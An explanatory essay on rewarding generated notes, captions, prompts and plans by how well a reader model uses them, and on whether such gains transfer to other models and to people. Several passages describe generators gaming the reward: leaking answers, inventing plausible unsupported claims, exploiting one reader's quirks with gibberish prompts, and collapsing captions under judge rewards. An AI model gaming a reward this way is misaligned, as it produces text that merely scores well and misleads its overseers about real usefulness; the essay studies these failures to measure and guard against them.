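# Whether text optimised for one model reader also helps people and other models

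## Rewarding a text for how well its reader does

Developers can train a language model to write useful text by rewarding it when a reader uses the text to do a task well. The reader is nearly always a second language model. But the finished text often goes to people, or to a model other than the one used in training, and it is not obvious that text that helps one reader will help another.

Suppose a model writes a page of notes on a long report. A second model, which never sees the report, uses the notes to answer ten questions about it, and the first model receives a reward for each correct answer. The first model is the generator, the second is the reader, and answering the questions is the task. The notes are the artifact, which is whatever the generator produces for the reader to use. In other applications, the artifact may be a summary, a plan, an explanation, an image caption or a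 prompt. A downstream-success reward is one based on the reader's performance rather than on anyone's opinion of the text.

Real experiments come close to this. In *MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026), a model read scientific papers in chunks of 500 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) while keeping running notes of at most 500 tokens in total. After the last chunk of each paper, a reader model answered five multiple-choice questions about the paper from the notes alone.

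The idea is older than today's chatbots. *Reinforced Extractive Summarization with Question-Focused Rewards* (2018) proposed rewarding a summary if a model could use it in place of the document to answer important questions about the document. The questions were sentences from human-written abstracts, each with one word blanked out. A follow-up, *Guiding Extractive Summarization with Question-Answering Rewards* (2019), combined question-answering success with fluency, adequacy and length in its reward. *CapWAP* (2020) applied the method to image captions, with a reader that could only copy a span of words from the caption. Readers in recent work are general-purpose language models, which can do far more with a text and respond to it in stranger ways.

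### One step of training

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a rule gives each output a numerical score, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This requires a way to score outputs, but no correct outputs to copy.

For the notes, a step goes like this. The generator writes several sets of notes on the same report, say four. (Language models choose their words partly at random, so repeated attempts differ.) The reader answers the ten questions from the first set, then starts afresh with the second, and so on. Say it gets 9, 7, 6 and 6 right. The procedure now compares each set of notes with its own group:

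advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The average here is 7 and the standard deviation about 1.22, so the four advantages are roughly 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. The update makes the first set of notes more probable and the last two less probable, while the second set has no effect. Training then moves on to the next report. Most versions add a penalty to keep the generator from drifting too far from its starting model. The reader is frozen, meaning its weights never change.

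Several recent projects use this group comparison with other artifacts. *CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to caption images. The model writes a group of captions, and a small text-only model that cannot see the image answers multiple-choice questions from each one. Each caption's reward is the share of correct answers. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025) rewards explanations of already solved maths and coding problems, largely by the probability a student model assigns to the known solution after reading the explanation. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (Berthon and van der Schaar, 2025) judges a written summary of what a school pupil knows by how well a second model can predict the pupil's other answers from it.

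In the basic version, the generator gets only one number per set of notes. The update doesn't identify which sentence raised the score or why that sentence worked.

### The gain and its baseline

Nine out of ten sounds like good notes. But perhaps the reader could have answered seven of the questions without them, because the report covers familiar ground. The useful quantity is the gain: the reader's score with the notes minus its score without them. A reader that already knows 7 of the 10 answers can gain at most 3, however good the notes are, and here it gains 2. Compare a reader that knows only 1 answer and reaches 8 with its notes. Its final score is lower and its gain is 7. (The comparison can also be with another text, such as the notes the generator wrote before training, so long as one says which.)

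*WST* (Ge, Li and Huang, 2025) rewards a small model for how much its instructions improve a larger model's score. The reward is the larger model's mean score with the instructions minus its mean score over ten earlier runs without them. Jeong and colleagues also subtract a no-notes baseline from one part of their reward, because easy targets score well even when the notes are uninformative, and hard ones score badly even when the notes are thorough.

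Subtracting the baseline doesn't change which set of notes scores highest when the procedure only compares notes on the same report, because the same 7 comes off every score in the group. The baseline matters when someone compares scores across reports or readers, or wants to interpret the final score.

Xing and colleagues deal with the problem before training by keeping only questions that a model answers correctly with the image and wrongly without it. This pushes the baseline towards zero, at least for the filtering model. The text-only reader in training was a different model and might still have guessed some answers.

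A reader that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing, so Jeong and colleagues let their reader decline to answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses a third of a point, so blind guessing averages zero. On this scale, the untrained model's notes scored 31.3%. Training on the answers alone raised this to 54.4%, and adding denser step-by-step rewards raised it to 66.4%.

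A text can also make its reader do worse. Ge and colleagues found that instructions from one of OpenAI's GPT-4o models, with no special training, left the reader slightly worse off on two of their three benchmarks. In the dialogue experiment in *MaxIM*, an assistant consulted notes on a user's goals and preferences while talking to the user. One version of the generator, trained on a rating of how accurate its final notes were, earned 8.79 out of 10 on that rating. The assistant scored about 8.3 out of 10 for user satisfaction with those notes, compared with 8.58 without any notes.

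### Why reward use, and why a model does the reading

That generator was rewarded for the quality of its notes, not for what the assistant did with them. Text is usually scored this way, and the argument for rewarding downstream success is largely an objection to this practice. The usual scores count how many words a text shares with a human-written reference, or use a judge model to rate how good the text seems. Both depend on how the text looks, so a generator trained on them will learn to produce text that looks good without being useful.

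In *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023) rewarded a captioning model when a frozen image-search model could use its caption to pick the right picture out of 100. On a large collection of web images, this training raised the search model's accuracy from 82.5% to 94.4%, but lowered a standard measure of the captions' resemblance to human ones from 87 to 55. For one picture, the ordinary captioner exactly reproduced the human caption, "digital art selected for the #", which is no help in finding the picture. The retrained captioner wrote "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars".

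Judge models failed in a different way when Xing and colleagues used them as the source of reward. One judge gave higher scores to short captions, and the captions shrank until the generator produced only ":description". Another gave higher scores to long captions, and the generator learned to write long passages that had little to do with the image. The researchers then had a language model answer benchmark questions from the captions. Captions from the untrained model gave an average score of 39.9, those from the generators trained with the two judges gave 38.4 and 42.5, and those from the generator trained with the reader-based reward gave 48.3. The comparison somewhat favours the reader-based reward, because the model that answered the questions was a fine-tuned version of the reader used in training, but a different test reader would not have made ":description" a useful caption.

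So use is the better thing to measure. But training requires too many measurements to make them all on people, even though people will read the notes. Dessì and colleagues ran about 56,000 updates on that web collection with 100 captions in each, or 5.6 million captions in total. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need more than 15,000 hours. Even one careful study with people is expensive, and a training run needs the equivalent of thousands.

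The other obstacle is that the training step needs the same reader to take the same test from four different sets of notes. A person remembers the first set when reading the second, whereas a frozen model starts each time from the same state. A model reader's answers also vary, however. Xing and colleagues found that captions were better when their reader answered four sampled questions per caption instead of one (an average of 48.4 against 47.3), because single answers were too noisy. But asking a few more questions of a model with 3 billion parameters, small by current standards, takes very little compute, and multiple-choice answers can be checked by exact match.

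### Four ways for the score to rise

If the reader answers 6 questions correctly with notes from the untrained generator and 9 with notes from the trained generator, what changed?

The new notes may simply contain better information, including facts needed to answer the questions that the old notes left out. In Jeong and colleagues' scientific-reading experiment, a checking model found that the source paper supported 54 claims in the trained generator's notes and 33 in the untrained model's, with both limited to 500 tokens. The limit matters because a generator can also cover more questions by writing more. *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), which extends the captioning work to video, guards against such padding with a bonus that stays at its full value up to 2,048 tokens and then shrinks, reaching zero at 3,072.

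The new text may also contain the same facts in a form that is easier to use. The old notes gave sales for two years, and the new ones give the difference, which is the answer to question 4. Berthon and van der Schaar simulated pupils who each answered about 200 arithmetic questions. If a pupil goes wrong whenever a 6 appears, the answers contain plenty of evidence of it, but ordinary model-written summaries often miss such patterns. When the researchers instead supplied a correct written description of the pupil's skills and misconceptions, GPT-4o predicted the answers with 98% accuracy.

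The generator can also earn the reward by leaking answers. If it has seen the ten questions, it can write just "B, D, A, A" and so on, and these notes will get full reward even though they don't help anyone answer a different question. Cetin and colleagues give their generator the solution by design, and they identify the extreme case as an explanation that just repeats the solution. To discourage this, they subtract a penalty when the explanation contains steps to which the student model assigns low probability given only the question.

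Jeong and colleagues describe a problem similar to the leak but subtler, in which a generator invents plausible text that leads the reader to the right answer but has no support in the source. To counter this, they add a reward for staying close to the source. The evidence that notes need this reward is mixed. In the dialogue notes, 6.5% of claims were fabricated or distorted without it, compared with 4.3% with it. In the notes on scientific papers, the rate was around 1% or lower in both cases, and slightly lower without the reward. Perhaps the generator has to infer more from a conversation than from a paper, which states things outright.

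The last possibility is a quirk, a way of responding to text that one reader or family of readers has but the audience, the readers for whom the text is finally meant, does not share. A mundane example is that language models tend to favour certain answer positions in multiple-choice questions, which is why Xing and colleagues shuffle the options every time. A more bizarre one comes from *RLPROMPT* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which trained a generator to write prompts of two or five tokens that would help a frozen model of that period sort text into categories such as positive and negative reviews. The five-token prompts beat human-written ones on every dataset in the paper's main comparison, yet they were very often ungrammatical gibberish that is hard to call informative.

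These four can occur together in one page of notes, and training reinforces all of them alike. A person who reads the notes should benefit from better information, and probably from easier access to it. They benefit from a leaked answer only if they face the same ten questions, and perhaps not at all from a quirk. The reader's score is 9 in every case, so nobody can tell from the reward alone which of the four produced it.

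## What it means for a gain to carry over to another reader

When the reward can't distinguish useful notes from a quirk of the reader, the easiest next step is to test the same notes on a different reader. The experimenter freezes the notes so that nobody can adjust them to suit the new reader, keeps the questions, instructions and scoring the same, and measures the new reader's score with and without the notes. If the notes raise its score too, the gain has transferred. The reader whose success shaped the text is the tuning reader, and a held-out reader is one that played no part in producing, rewarding or selecting the text.

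In *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) apply the same subtraction to systems that look up passages and give them to a model before it answers a question. They count a passage as useful to a model only if it raises that model's accuracy, so by this definition usefulness always depends on the reader.

### The transfer table and the retained share

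With several readers, the results fit in a table with a row for each reader and a column for each reader the text was tuned on. *Can Discrete Information Extraction Prompts Generalize Across Language Models?* (Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues, 2023) provides such a table for prompts meant to make a model complete facts such as Dante's place of birth. A search algorithm called AutoPrompt built a five-token prompt for each type of fact by repeatedly swapping in tokens that made the right answer more likely for one chosen model. The researchers then tried the finished prompts on other models.

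Subtracting each model's accuracy with human-written prompts from its accuracy with the tuned ones gives these gains, in percentage points, for three small models of that period:

| Reader | Tuned on BERT | Tuned on GPT-2 | Tuned on T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (base) | +15.3 | −16.8 | −14.0 |
| GPT-2 (medium) | +0.6 | +4.9 | −1.2 |
| T5 (large) | +4.1 | +0.7 | +13.8 |

The diagonal shows each tuning reader's own gain. Reading down a column shows what happened to one set of prompts as the reader changed, and a single number can summarise each step:

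retained share = new reader's gain ÷ tuning reader's gain

T5 kept 27% of the gain from the prompts tuned on BERT, and GPT-2 kept 4%. This retained share can become extreme when the model used for tuning gained little. For the prompts tuned on GPT-2, BERT's retained share is about −350%, because a small gain for GPT-2 came with a large loss for BERT. The raw gains should always appear next to the retained share.

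T5 scored 32.3% with prompts optimised for BERT and 42.0% with prompts optimised for T5 itself. Rakotonirina and colleagues compare every score with the one a reader gets from its own prompts, so they record this as a drop of 9.7 points. Compared with human-written prompts, the same result is a gain of 4.1 points. The gain is useful to someone deciding whether to reuse BERT's prompts or write some by hand, and the drop to someone deciding whether to run a new search.

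The choice of baseline can also make a gain seem to carry over when it doesn't. Suppose readers A and B each answer 3 questions out of 10 correctly with no notes, and 6 with notes from the untrained generator. After the generator is trained against A, its notes raise A's score to 9 but leave B's at 6. B's gain is half of A's if the baseline is no notes, but zero if the baseline is the untrained notes, because B already scored 6 with those.

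### Average gain, ranking and agreement

A claim that text optimised for reader A "transfers" to reader B can mean that B does better on average with the text than without it. It can also mean that the ranking of drafts carries over, so that the best draft for A is also the best for B. Or it can mean only that readers given the same text agree more with one another, though they may agree on a wrong answer. Evidence for one of these claims is often taken as evidence for another.

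Here are invented gains, in questions answered, from four drafts of notes on the same report:

| Draft | Gain for A | Gain for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 4 | 3 |

Every draft helps both readers, and on average B keeps 75% of A's gain. But if a developer tests all four drafts on A and gives B the one that scores best, B gets draft 1 and gains 2. B would have gained 3 on average from a draft picked at random, so testing on A made B's result worse. Selecting the best of several drafts only works for B if the drafts rank in at least roughly the same order for both readers.

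Training depends on the ranking in the same way. With A as the reader, the group comparison makes draft 1 more likely and penalises drafts 3 and 4 equally, although draft 3 is the best for B. The average gain is enough only for a simpler decision, such as whether to give B any notes at all.

*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in a real experiment. Step-by-step plans helped both people and a model on average. But when two plans were compared, the one that was better for the model was also better for people in only 57% of pairs for maths and 63% for trivia, where guessing would give 50%.

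Rankings of individual texts can also differ between models. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) compared 58 wordings of a scoring prompt on six models. For almost all pairs of models, a wording's performance on one correlated only weakly with its performance on the other. However, most wordings performed about equally well within a given model, so there may have been little ranking to transfer. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) ranked adjectives by how strongly they affected a model. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was close to zero between model families (0.12 for Phi-3 and Llama 3 70B, for example). Two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4o mini, reached 0.44. These correlations are indirect evidence at best, because an adjective can strongly affect a model without being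 useful.

Rankings of the models that write the text look much steadier. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected written reasoning from 12 models, gave a weaker model increasingly long opening portions of each piece, and recorded whether it could finish the problem correctly. They averaged the results into a score for each of the 12 models. The rankings from two different weak readers correlated at 0.90. But each score averages over many pieces of reasoning, so the peculiarities of single pieces largely cancel out. A developer could use such a result to choose which model should write the notes, but not to choose among that model's four drafts.

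Agreement among readers needs separate treatment because it can rise without any reader benefiting. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave five models the same written reasoning on 100 questions that required a clinical calculation, after removing any explicit statement of the answer. Agreement among the models rose from 25% to 66%, but some of the answers they agreed on were wrong. When the reasoning came from OpenThinker-7B, one of the weaker models, all five readers answered between 21% and 26% of the questions correctly. Accuracy had risen from 10% for the weakest reader and fallen from 45% for the strongest.

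The same researchers also trained two small models to answer these questions correctly and gave the five readers each model's reasoning from before and after training. For one model, training raised the readers' agreement from 0.11 to 0.39, but their accuracy went from 0.30 to 0.29. For the other, agreement and accuracy both rose substantially, so measuring agreement alone would have made training look successful in both cases.

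In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed readers progressively more of a stronger model's reasoning on competition maths problems and, in one analysis, stopped as soon as two readers gave the same answer. The answers chosen this way were 27 percentage points less accurate than the stronger model's own. Requiring four readers to agree reduced the gap to 12 points.

### Written, selected and optimised text

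The more a reader's scores shaped a text, the more the text is likely to depend on that reader. At the lowest level of influence, a model wrote the text without using any reader's score. At the next level, a developer kept the draft with which a particular reader did best. At the highest, a training run or search adjusted the text thousands of times to raise one reader's score. A transfer result at one level may not hold at another.

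Cheng and colleagues passed reasoning between models, but the models that wrote it had not learned from a reader's success. The weakest reader solved 16% of the maths problems by itself, yet with complete reasoning from stronger models the readers came, on average, within 0.2 points of the models that wrote it. *CoT-X* (2025) shortened the reasoning and tested all 64 pairings of eight writers with eight readers, again without the writers learning from the readers. Pal and colleagues did train their models, but rewarded them for their own answers rather than a reader's. These results show that models can read one another's ordinary prose, but not what happens once a generator has been able to learn what one reader responds to.

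Selection alone can fit text to a particular reader, even when people wrote every word. Zhang and colleagues tested existing passages one at a time and kept those that turned a given model's wrong answer into a right one. On a set of real Google queries, Llama 3.1 8B answered 36% correctly with no passage, 70% with passages chosen by human annotators, and 80% with passages selected for it this way. Each of the four models did best with passages selected for it, next best with the annotators' choices, and worst with passages selected for another model.

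That ordering probably overstates how differently the models read. The researchers kept a passage for a model because the model had answered the same question correctly with it, so the selection method partly explains each model's lead with its own passages. When a model could already answer a question correctly without a passage, no passage could improve its answer, so its selection included none for that question, even if another model needed one.

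Luck can also lower the retained share. Suppose five drafts are equally good and the reader's score on each varies by a question or so. The top-scoring draft was probably lucky, and its score will tend to fall when anyone tries it again. The retained share then drops below 100% even if the gain doesn't depend on any quirk of the tuning reader. Measuring the tuning reader's gain again on fresh questions, and using that figure as the ratio's denominator, removes this effect.

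Optimisation can produce texts that no one would write and that would never appear among five drafts. AutoPrompt searched for 1,000 rounds on each type of fact and could use any sequence of tokens. Its prompts transferred poorly, which is a reason to be wary of intensive search against one reader, but not of choosing the better of two readable summaries. Ordinary reasoning transfers easily, but that isn't evidence that notes will still transfer after thousands of updates against one frozen model.

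### Where a missing gain misleads

A reader that already knows everything in a text gains nothing from it, even if the text is good. Partial knowledge also distorts comparisons between gains. Llama 3.1 8B gained 34 points from human-chosen passages on the Google queries and only 15 on the trivia questions in TriviaQA. But it could already answer 76% of the trivia questions unaided, which left 24 points to gain, compared with 64 on the queries. As a share of the points available, the gain was 54% on the queries and 62% on the trivia, so the trivia gain was larger. When a reader has almost no room to improve, a gain of zero is no evidence either way, and the test needs harder questions or a reader that knows less.

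A gain can also fail to transfer because the new reader lacks knowledge that the intended audience has. For example, notes for cardiologists, full of standard abbreviations, might help the tuning reader but not a small held-out model that never learned the abbreviations. By the definition, the gain didn't transfer to that model, but that doesn't matter for the cardiologists, who know the abbreviations. Zhang and colleagues found signs of this in real passages. Among passages that human annotators had judged to contain the answer, those that failed to help a model tended to have wording that was less predictable to that model. A held-out reader should therefore have roughly the same knowledge as the audience, or its failures will be hard to interpret.

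A reader can like a text without benefiting from it. The definition doesn't include preferences, so if two readers both favour draft 1, that doesn't mean a gain has carried over. Roytburg and colleagues checked whether reward models, which learn to score text largely from judgements about which of two responses is better, would favour the reasoning that helped weak readers most. For individual pieces of reasoning, the correlation between the reward models' scores and the benefit to weak readers was about zero. Pal and colleagues found that people gave higher ratings to explanations that produced more agreement between models. But the study had 15 participants and four sources of explanations, and participants rated how clear the reasoning was without using it to solve anything.

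### Transfer as a check on the reward

The reason to run a transfer test comes from psychology, where researchers measure things they can't observe directly, such as personality. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the central idea to Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl in 1955. If two tests measure the same thing, their results should correlate (convergent validity), and they should correlate more with each other than with tests of something else (discriminant validity). *Measuring what Matters* (2025) similarly says that results should correlate "with, and only with," tests of similar phenomena.

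A downstream-success reward is meant to measure how useful a text is, and another reader's gain is a second measure of that usefulness. If texts that score well with A also help B, the reward has passed a test of convergent validity. If they don't, at least one of the two readers is a poor measure of usefulness to the audience, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to 56 tests of language models and gives two reasons for caution. First, the comparison measure may be invalid, and many of the measures in use have not been properly validated. Second, two tests can agree because they share a method. In some cases, benchmarks with the same scoring format correlated more strongly than benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same concept. Two language models that answer the same multiple-choice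 questions from the same page are being tested by nearly the same method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

The discriminant half of the logic is to check whether the reward follows something other than usefulness, most obviously length. Roytburg and colleagues found that authors who wrote more tended to help weak readers more, with a correlation of 0.68. After they controlled for length, the new ranking of authors still correlated with the original at 0.73. When they discarded every portion of reasoning in which the correct answer had already appeared, the ranking again stayed close to the original, with an average correlation of 0.84.

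That last check matters because a gain from a leaked answer also carries over to other readers. When Cheng and colleagues made readers answer maths problems directly from the supplied reasoning, with no further working, 94.5% of first successes came at or after the point where the text stated the answer. Testing on a second reader can expose a gain that depends on a quirk of the first, but it doesn't rule out a leaked answer, because the second reader will copy it just as readily.

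## How far gains carry from one language model to another

When a prompt optimised for one language model is given to another, the effect ranges from a loss in performance to a gain larger than the first model's. Prompts made of numbers instead of words have transferred worst, prompts assembled one token at a time have on average kept little of their gain, and recent instructions in ordinary English have transferred best. But the English instructions were also tested on newer models, which follow instructions far better than the models of a few years ago, so the type of prompt may not explain all of the difference.

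### Prompts assembled token by token

AutoPrompt builds five-token prompts for completing facts, searching for one token at a time. It uses the model's gradients, which estimate how a small change to the input would change the output, to shortlist the tokens that would most raise the probability of the right answers. It then tests the shortlist on a fresh batch of facts and keeps the best token. Because gradients come from inside the model, the search can fit a prompt very closely to that model. For an organisation's location, the human-written prompt was "is located in", while the search on BERT base produced "contrasts slalomgraphers headquartered in".

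Rakotonirina and colleagues used 15 models from around 2019, with 60 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of facts each model completed correctly with human-written prompts, with prompts tuned on BERT base or T5 large, and with prompts tuned on the model itself.

| Reader | Human-written | Tuned on BERT base | Tuned on T5 large | Tuned on itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
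| BERT base | 34.8 | 50.1 | 20.8 | 50.1 |
| BERT large | 35.8 | 47.0 | 26.4 | 49.5 |
| DistilBERT | 6.8 | 15.8 | 4.7 | 29.8 |
| RoBERTa base | 26.4 | 32.3 | 20.3 | 39.6 |
| RoBERTa large | 31.6 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 44.1 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 23.8 | 31.7 | 17.2 | 41.2 |
| BART base | 23.0 | 29.0 | 21.6 | 39.6 |
| BART large | 27.1 | 26.7 | 20.3 | 26.6 |
| T5 small | 14.9 | 15.8 | 11.9 | 31.4 |
| T5 base | 24.4 | 29.3 | 26.6 | 39.6 |
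| T5 large | 28.2 | 32.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| GPT-2 | 7.2 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 11.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 13.7 | 14.4 | 12.5 | 18.6 |
| GPT-2 large | 15.5 | 18.0 | 13.5 | 12.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 17.0 | 18.3 | 13.1 | 15.4 |

The prompts tuned on BERT base helped less on models that differed more from it. They beat human-written prompts by 15.3 points on BERT base and by an average of 10.1 on the other two BERT models. The average gain was 6.7 on the three RoBERTa models, which also learned by filling in blanks. It fell to 3.1 on the BART and T5 models, which take in the whole input and then write an output, and to 0.5 on the GPT-2 models, which read only from left to right.

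The GPT-2 figure is weaker evidence against transfer than it seems, because there was little gain to transfer. Even prompts tuned on each GPT-2 model itself beat the human-written ones by only 1.2 points on average, and the two largest GPT-2 models did better with BERT base's prompts than with their own. In the other groups, a model's own prompts gained it between 12 and 18 points on average, so the gains there could really decline with distance.

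Gains don't always carry over within a model family, though. T5 large gained 13.8 points from its own prompts, but T5 small did worse with them than with human-written ones, and both smaller T5 models did better with BERT base's prompts than with T5 large's. Across the 14 models not used in the tuning, T5 large's prompts averaged 17.2%, compared with 21.6% for human-written prompts. Performance also tended to drop more with prompts from larger models (a correlation of 0.6), which the researchers couldn't explain.

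Readable prompts carried over to other models no better than gibberish as a share of the original gain, and worse in absolute terms. Rakotonirina and colleagues also tested LPAQA, which collects readable wordings and picks whichever works best with a chosen model. Wordings picked for BERT large raised its score by 6.3 points and the other 14 models' scores by 1.6 on average, so about 26% of the gain survived. The gibberish optimised for BERT base raised its score by 15.3 points and the other models' scores by 4.1 on average, or 27% of the gain.

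OptiPrompt, a third method, directly adjusts the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent words, so its prompts contain no actual words. These prompts scored highest on the model they were tuned on, averaging 43.4% over the 15 models compared with 32.6% for AutoPrompt, but they were almost useless on other models. Prompts tuned on BERT base scored 48.3% on that model, 2.3% on RoBERTa base and 0.01% on GPT-2. The exceptions were mostly pairs like RoBERTa base and DistilRoBERTa, where one model is a smaller copy trained to imitate the other.

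### Reasoning and plans that steer without helping

Recent models write out their reasoning between two markers before they answer. In their test on clinical calculations, Pal and colleagues filled that space with another model's reasoning, minus any sentence that declared the answer, or left it empty as a baseline. Shared reasoning made the readers agree far more often, wrong answers included. The percentages of correct answers make a second transfer table:

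| Reader | No reasoning | From Nemotron | From OpenThinker | From GPT-OSS | From QwQ | From DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 1.5B | 10 | 14 | 21 | 26 | 34 | 31 |
| OpenThinker 7B | 18 | 15 | 24 | 44 | 37 | 40 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45 | 24 | 26 | 43 | 39 | 39 |
| QwQ 32B | 36 | 30 | 26 | 40 | 38 | 40 |
| DAPO 32B | 38 | 34 | 25 | 44 | 37 | 41 |
| Average | 29 | 23 | 24 | 39 | 37 | 38 |

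On average, reasoning from the three stronger models made readers more accurate than they were with no reasoning, while reasoning from the two weakest made them less accurate. But nearly all of the improvement went to the two weakest readers. GPT-OSS never beat its no-reasoning score of 45% with any model's reasoning, including its own. Borrowed reasoning mostly moved readers towards the accuracy of the model that wrote it, so it tended to help weak readers and hurt strong ones. There were only 100 questions, so differences of a few points could easily be chance.

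When the sentences stating the answer were deleted from GPT-OSS's reasoning, Nemotron, the weakest reader, lost the most. Its score fell from 39% to 26%, so nearly half of its 29-point gain had depended on seeing the answer. OpenThinker did no worse without those sentences.

In a second task, models had to work out an instruction from five examples of it, and it hardly mattered which model had written the reasoning they were given. Accuracy, measured by similarity to a reference text, averaged 0.55 with no reasoning and between 0.57 and 0.61 with reasoning from another model. It was 0.60 with Nemotron's reasoning, which had been very harmful on the clinical questions.

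Pal and colleagues trained two small models as writers with reinforcement learning. The DeepSeek model's own accuracy rose only from 11% to 18%, and its readers came to agree more without becoming more accurate. The Llama model's own accuracy rose from 12% to 45%, and its readers' accuracy rose from 25% to 44%. The readers may have benefited only when the writer had become much better at the questions, though with only two models this is a guess.

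In the survey of 15 computer science or healthcare researchers, ratings tracked agreement between models more closely than they tracked accuracy. Pal and colleagues collected ratings instead of task results largely because participants often lacked the medical expertise to solve the problems.

Plans can also change what several models do without making them more successful. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) gave tool-using models pairs of plans that differed only in which of two useful pieces of information to look up first. A model wrote the plans, and nobody optimised them for any reader. In simulated retail customer service, GPT-5.6 Luna looked up a given record in 91% of runs when the plan put it first, and in 0.3% when the plan put the other record first.

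When three models carried out whole tasks, however, the plans changed success rates by between −19.4 and +8.3 points compared with no plan. For the retail and airline tasks, every confidence interval included zero. The plans only reordered two lookups, so they were unlikely to help much, and this is weak evidence about plans in general. It does show that when one model follows a text, other models can follow it too without reliably performing better.

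Li and colleagues also found that the measured effect of a plan depends on what the model does without one. Without a plan, Luna usually looked up the first record in the list. When the researchers reversed the list, the share of runs without a plan in which Luna chose the original first record fell from 97% to zero. The measured effect of a plan that favoured this record therefore rose from 3 points to 100, although the plan was the same and Luna followed it every time. Two readers with different habits could show gains that differ this much from a text that both follow perfectly.

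### Passages chosen by results or by opinion

Whether retrieved passages appear to transfer also depends on the baseline. Zhang and colleagues describe passages selected for one model as not transferable, because each model did best with passages selected for it. But the passages transferred rather well when compared with having no passage.

On the Google queries, Llama 3.1 8B answered 36% correctly with no passage and 76% with passages selected for it from the top 20 search results. With passages selected for one of three Qwen3 models, it scored 64% to 66%, about ten points below its best score but nearly thirty above its score with no passage. Qwen3 8B scored 25% with no passage, 55% with passages selected for Llama, 58% to 61% with passages selected for larger Qwen3 models, and 75% with its own. Passages selected for models in its own family thus raised its score 3 to 6 points more than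 Llama's did. Part of each model's advantage with its own passages comes from the selection method itself.

Zhang and colleagues also gave each model the 20 search results and a draft answer, and asked it to list the passages it judged useful. These choices carried over almost perfectly between models, though Llama had very little gain to carry over. It scored 58% with all 20 results, 59% with its own choices and about 60% with any of the Qwen models' choices. Weaker models often did slightly better with a stronger model's choices than with their own.

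Selecting text based on actual success produced much larger gains than selecting it by asking for an opinion, though part of those gains was specific to one reader. The opinion-based selection suited all readers about equally, but hardly any of them benefited from it.

### Instructions in plain English

Newer prompt optimisers can get large gains that also transfer. In *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a model reads records of its own attempts at a task and feedback such as error messages, then rewrites its instructions. The optimiser tests each rewrite on a few examples and discards it if the score doesn't improve. It keeps a varied pool of candidates, including prompts that do best on only a few training problems, and returns the one with the highest average on a validation set.

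The resulting prompts read like advice from a colleague. One prompt, for questions that need two searches, told GPT-4.1 Mini to work out what the first search had missed. For example, if the first result gave the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, the next search should name the region.

The researchers tuned prompts on Qwen3 8B, a smaller model from a different developer, and used them unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-4.1 Mini's average over six benchmarks rose from 53.0% to 62.0%, compared with 65.2% when they tuned the prompts on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Its 9.0-point gain from the Qwen-tuned prompts was 94% of Qwen's own 9.6-point gain. The Qwen-tuned prompts also beat those that three other optimisers had produced by working directly on GPT-4.1 Mini.

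The gains varied a lot between benchmarks. Half of the total gain came from HotpotQA, whose questions require several documents, where the borrowed prompts added 27.7 points. On the two maths benchmarks they added 3.3 and 1.1 points, while direct tuning added 10.0 and 5.9. On HoVer, a fact-checking benchmark, GPT-4.1 Mini scored higher with Qwen's prompts (54.7%) than with its own (51.7%). Advice about how to search seems useful to any model that searches, while the maths prompts apparently contained less that was useful to both models.

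A prompt in readable English can still exploit a model's quirk. Agrawal and colleagues used an optimiser to search for a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini worse at competition maths. It found an ordinary instruction interspersed with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, which reduced accuracy from 76% to 10%. The same trivia presumably wouldn't make a person worse at maths.

The most recent measurements concern skill files, pages of instructions that an agent (a model that acts through tools) receives before it starts a task. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) improves such a file for one frozen model. A second model studies the first one's successes and failures and proposes a limited number of edits. The file changes only if the edited version scores higher on a separate set of tasks. On six benchmarks, the finished files raised GPT-5.5's average score by 23.5 points.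 A skill file for spreadsheet tasks, tuned on GPT-5.4, also raised the scores of every smaller GPT model tested.

Those files went through only one to four accepted edits, which gave them far less opportunity to fit a reader's quirks than thousands of training updates would.

Skills written by one developer's model also help other developers' models. In *CoEvoSkills* (2026), skills that Claude Opus 4.6 developed for itself raised its pass rate by 40.5 points and those of six other models by roughly 35 to 44 points. One of the six, GPT-5.2, reached 65.0% with Opus's skills and 69.8% with its own. Its own skills had added 40.2 points, so Opus's skills gave it about 88% of that gain. In *SkillCraft* (2026), procedures created by Claude worked every time for all four models tested, though on only eight tasks.

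*Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026) reports that skills from one agent that controls robots can help another. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, succeeded on its first attempt in 12% of simulated episodes without skills, and in 42% to 66% with skills from four other agents. The skills that gave it the most successes were not the ones that made it fastest. On a real robot, skills from GPT-6 Astra raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 13% to 70%, over 30 trials on six easy tasks.

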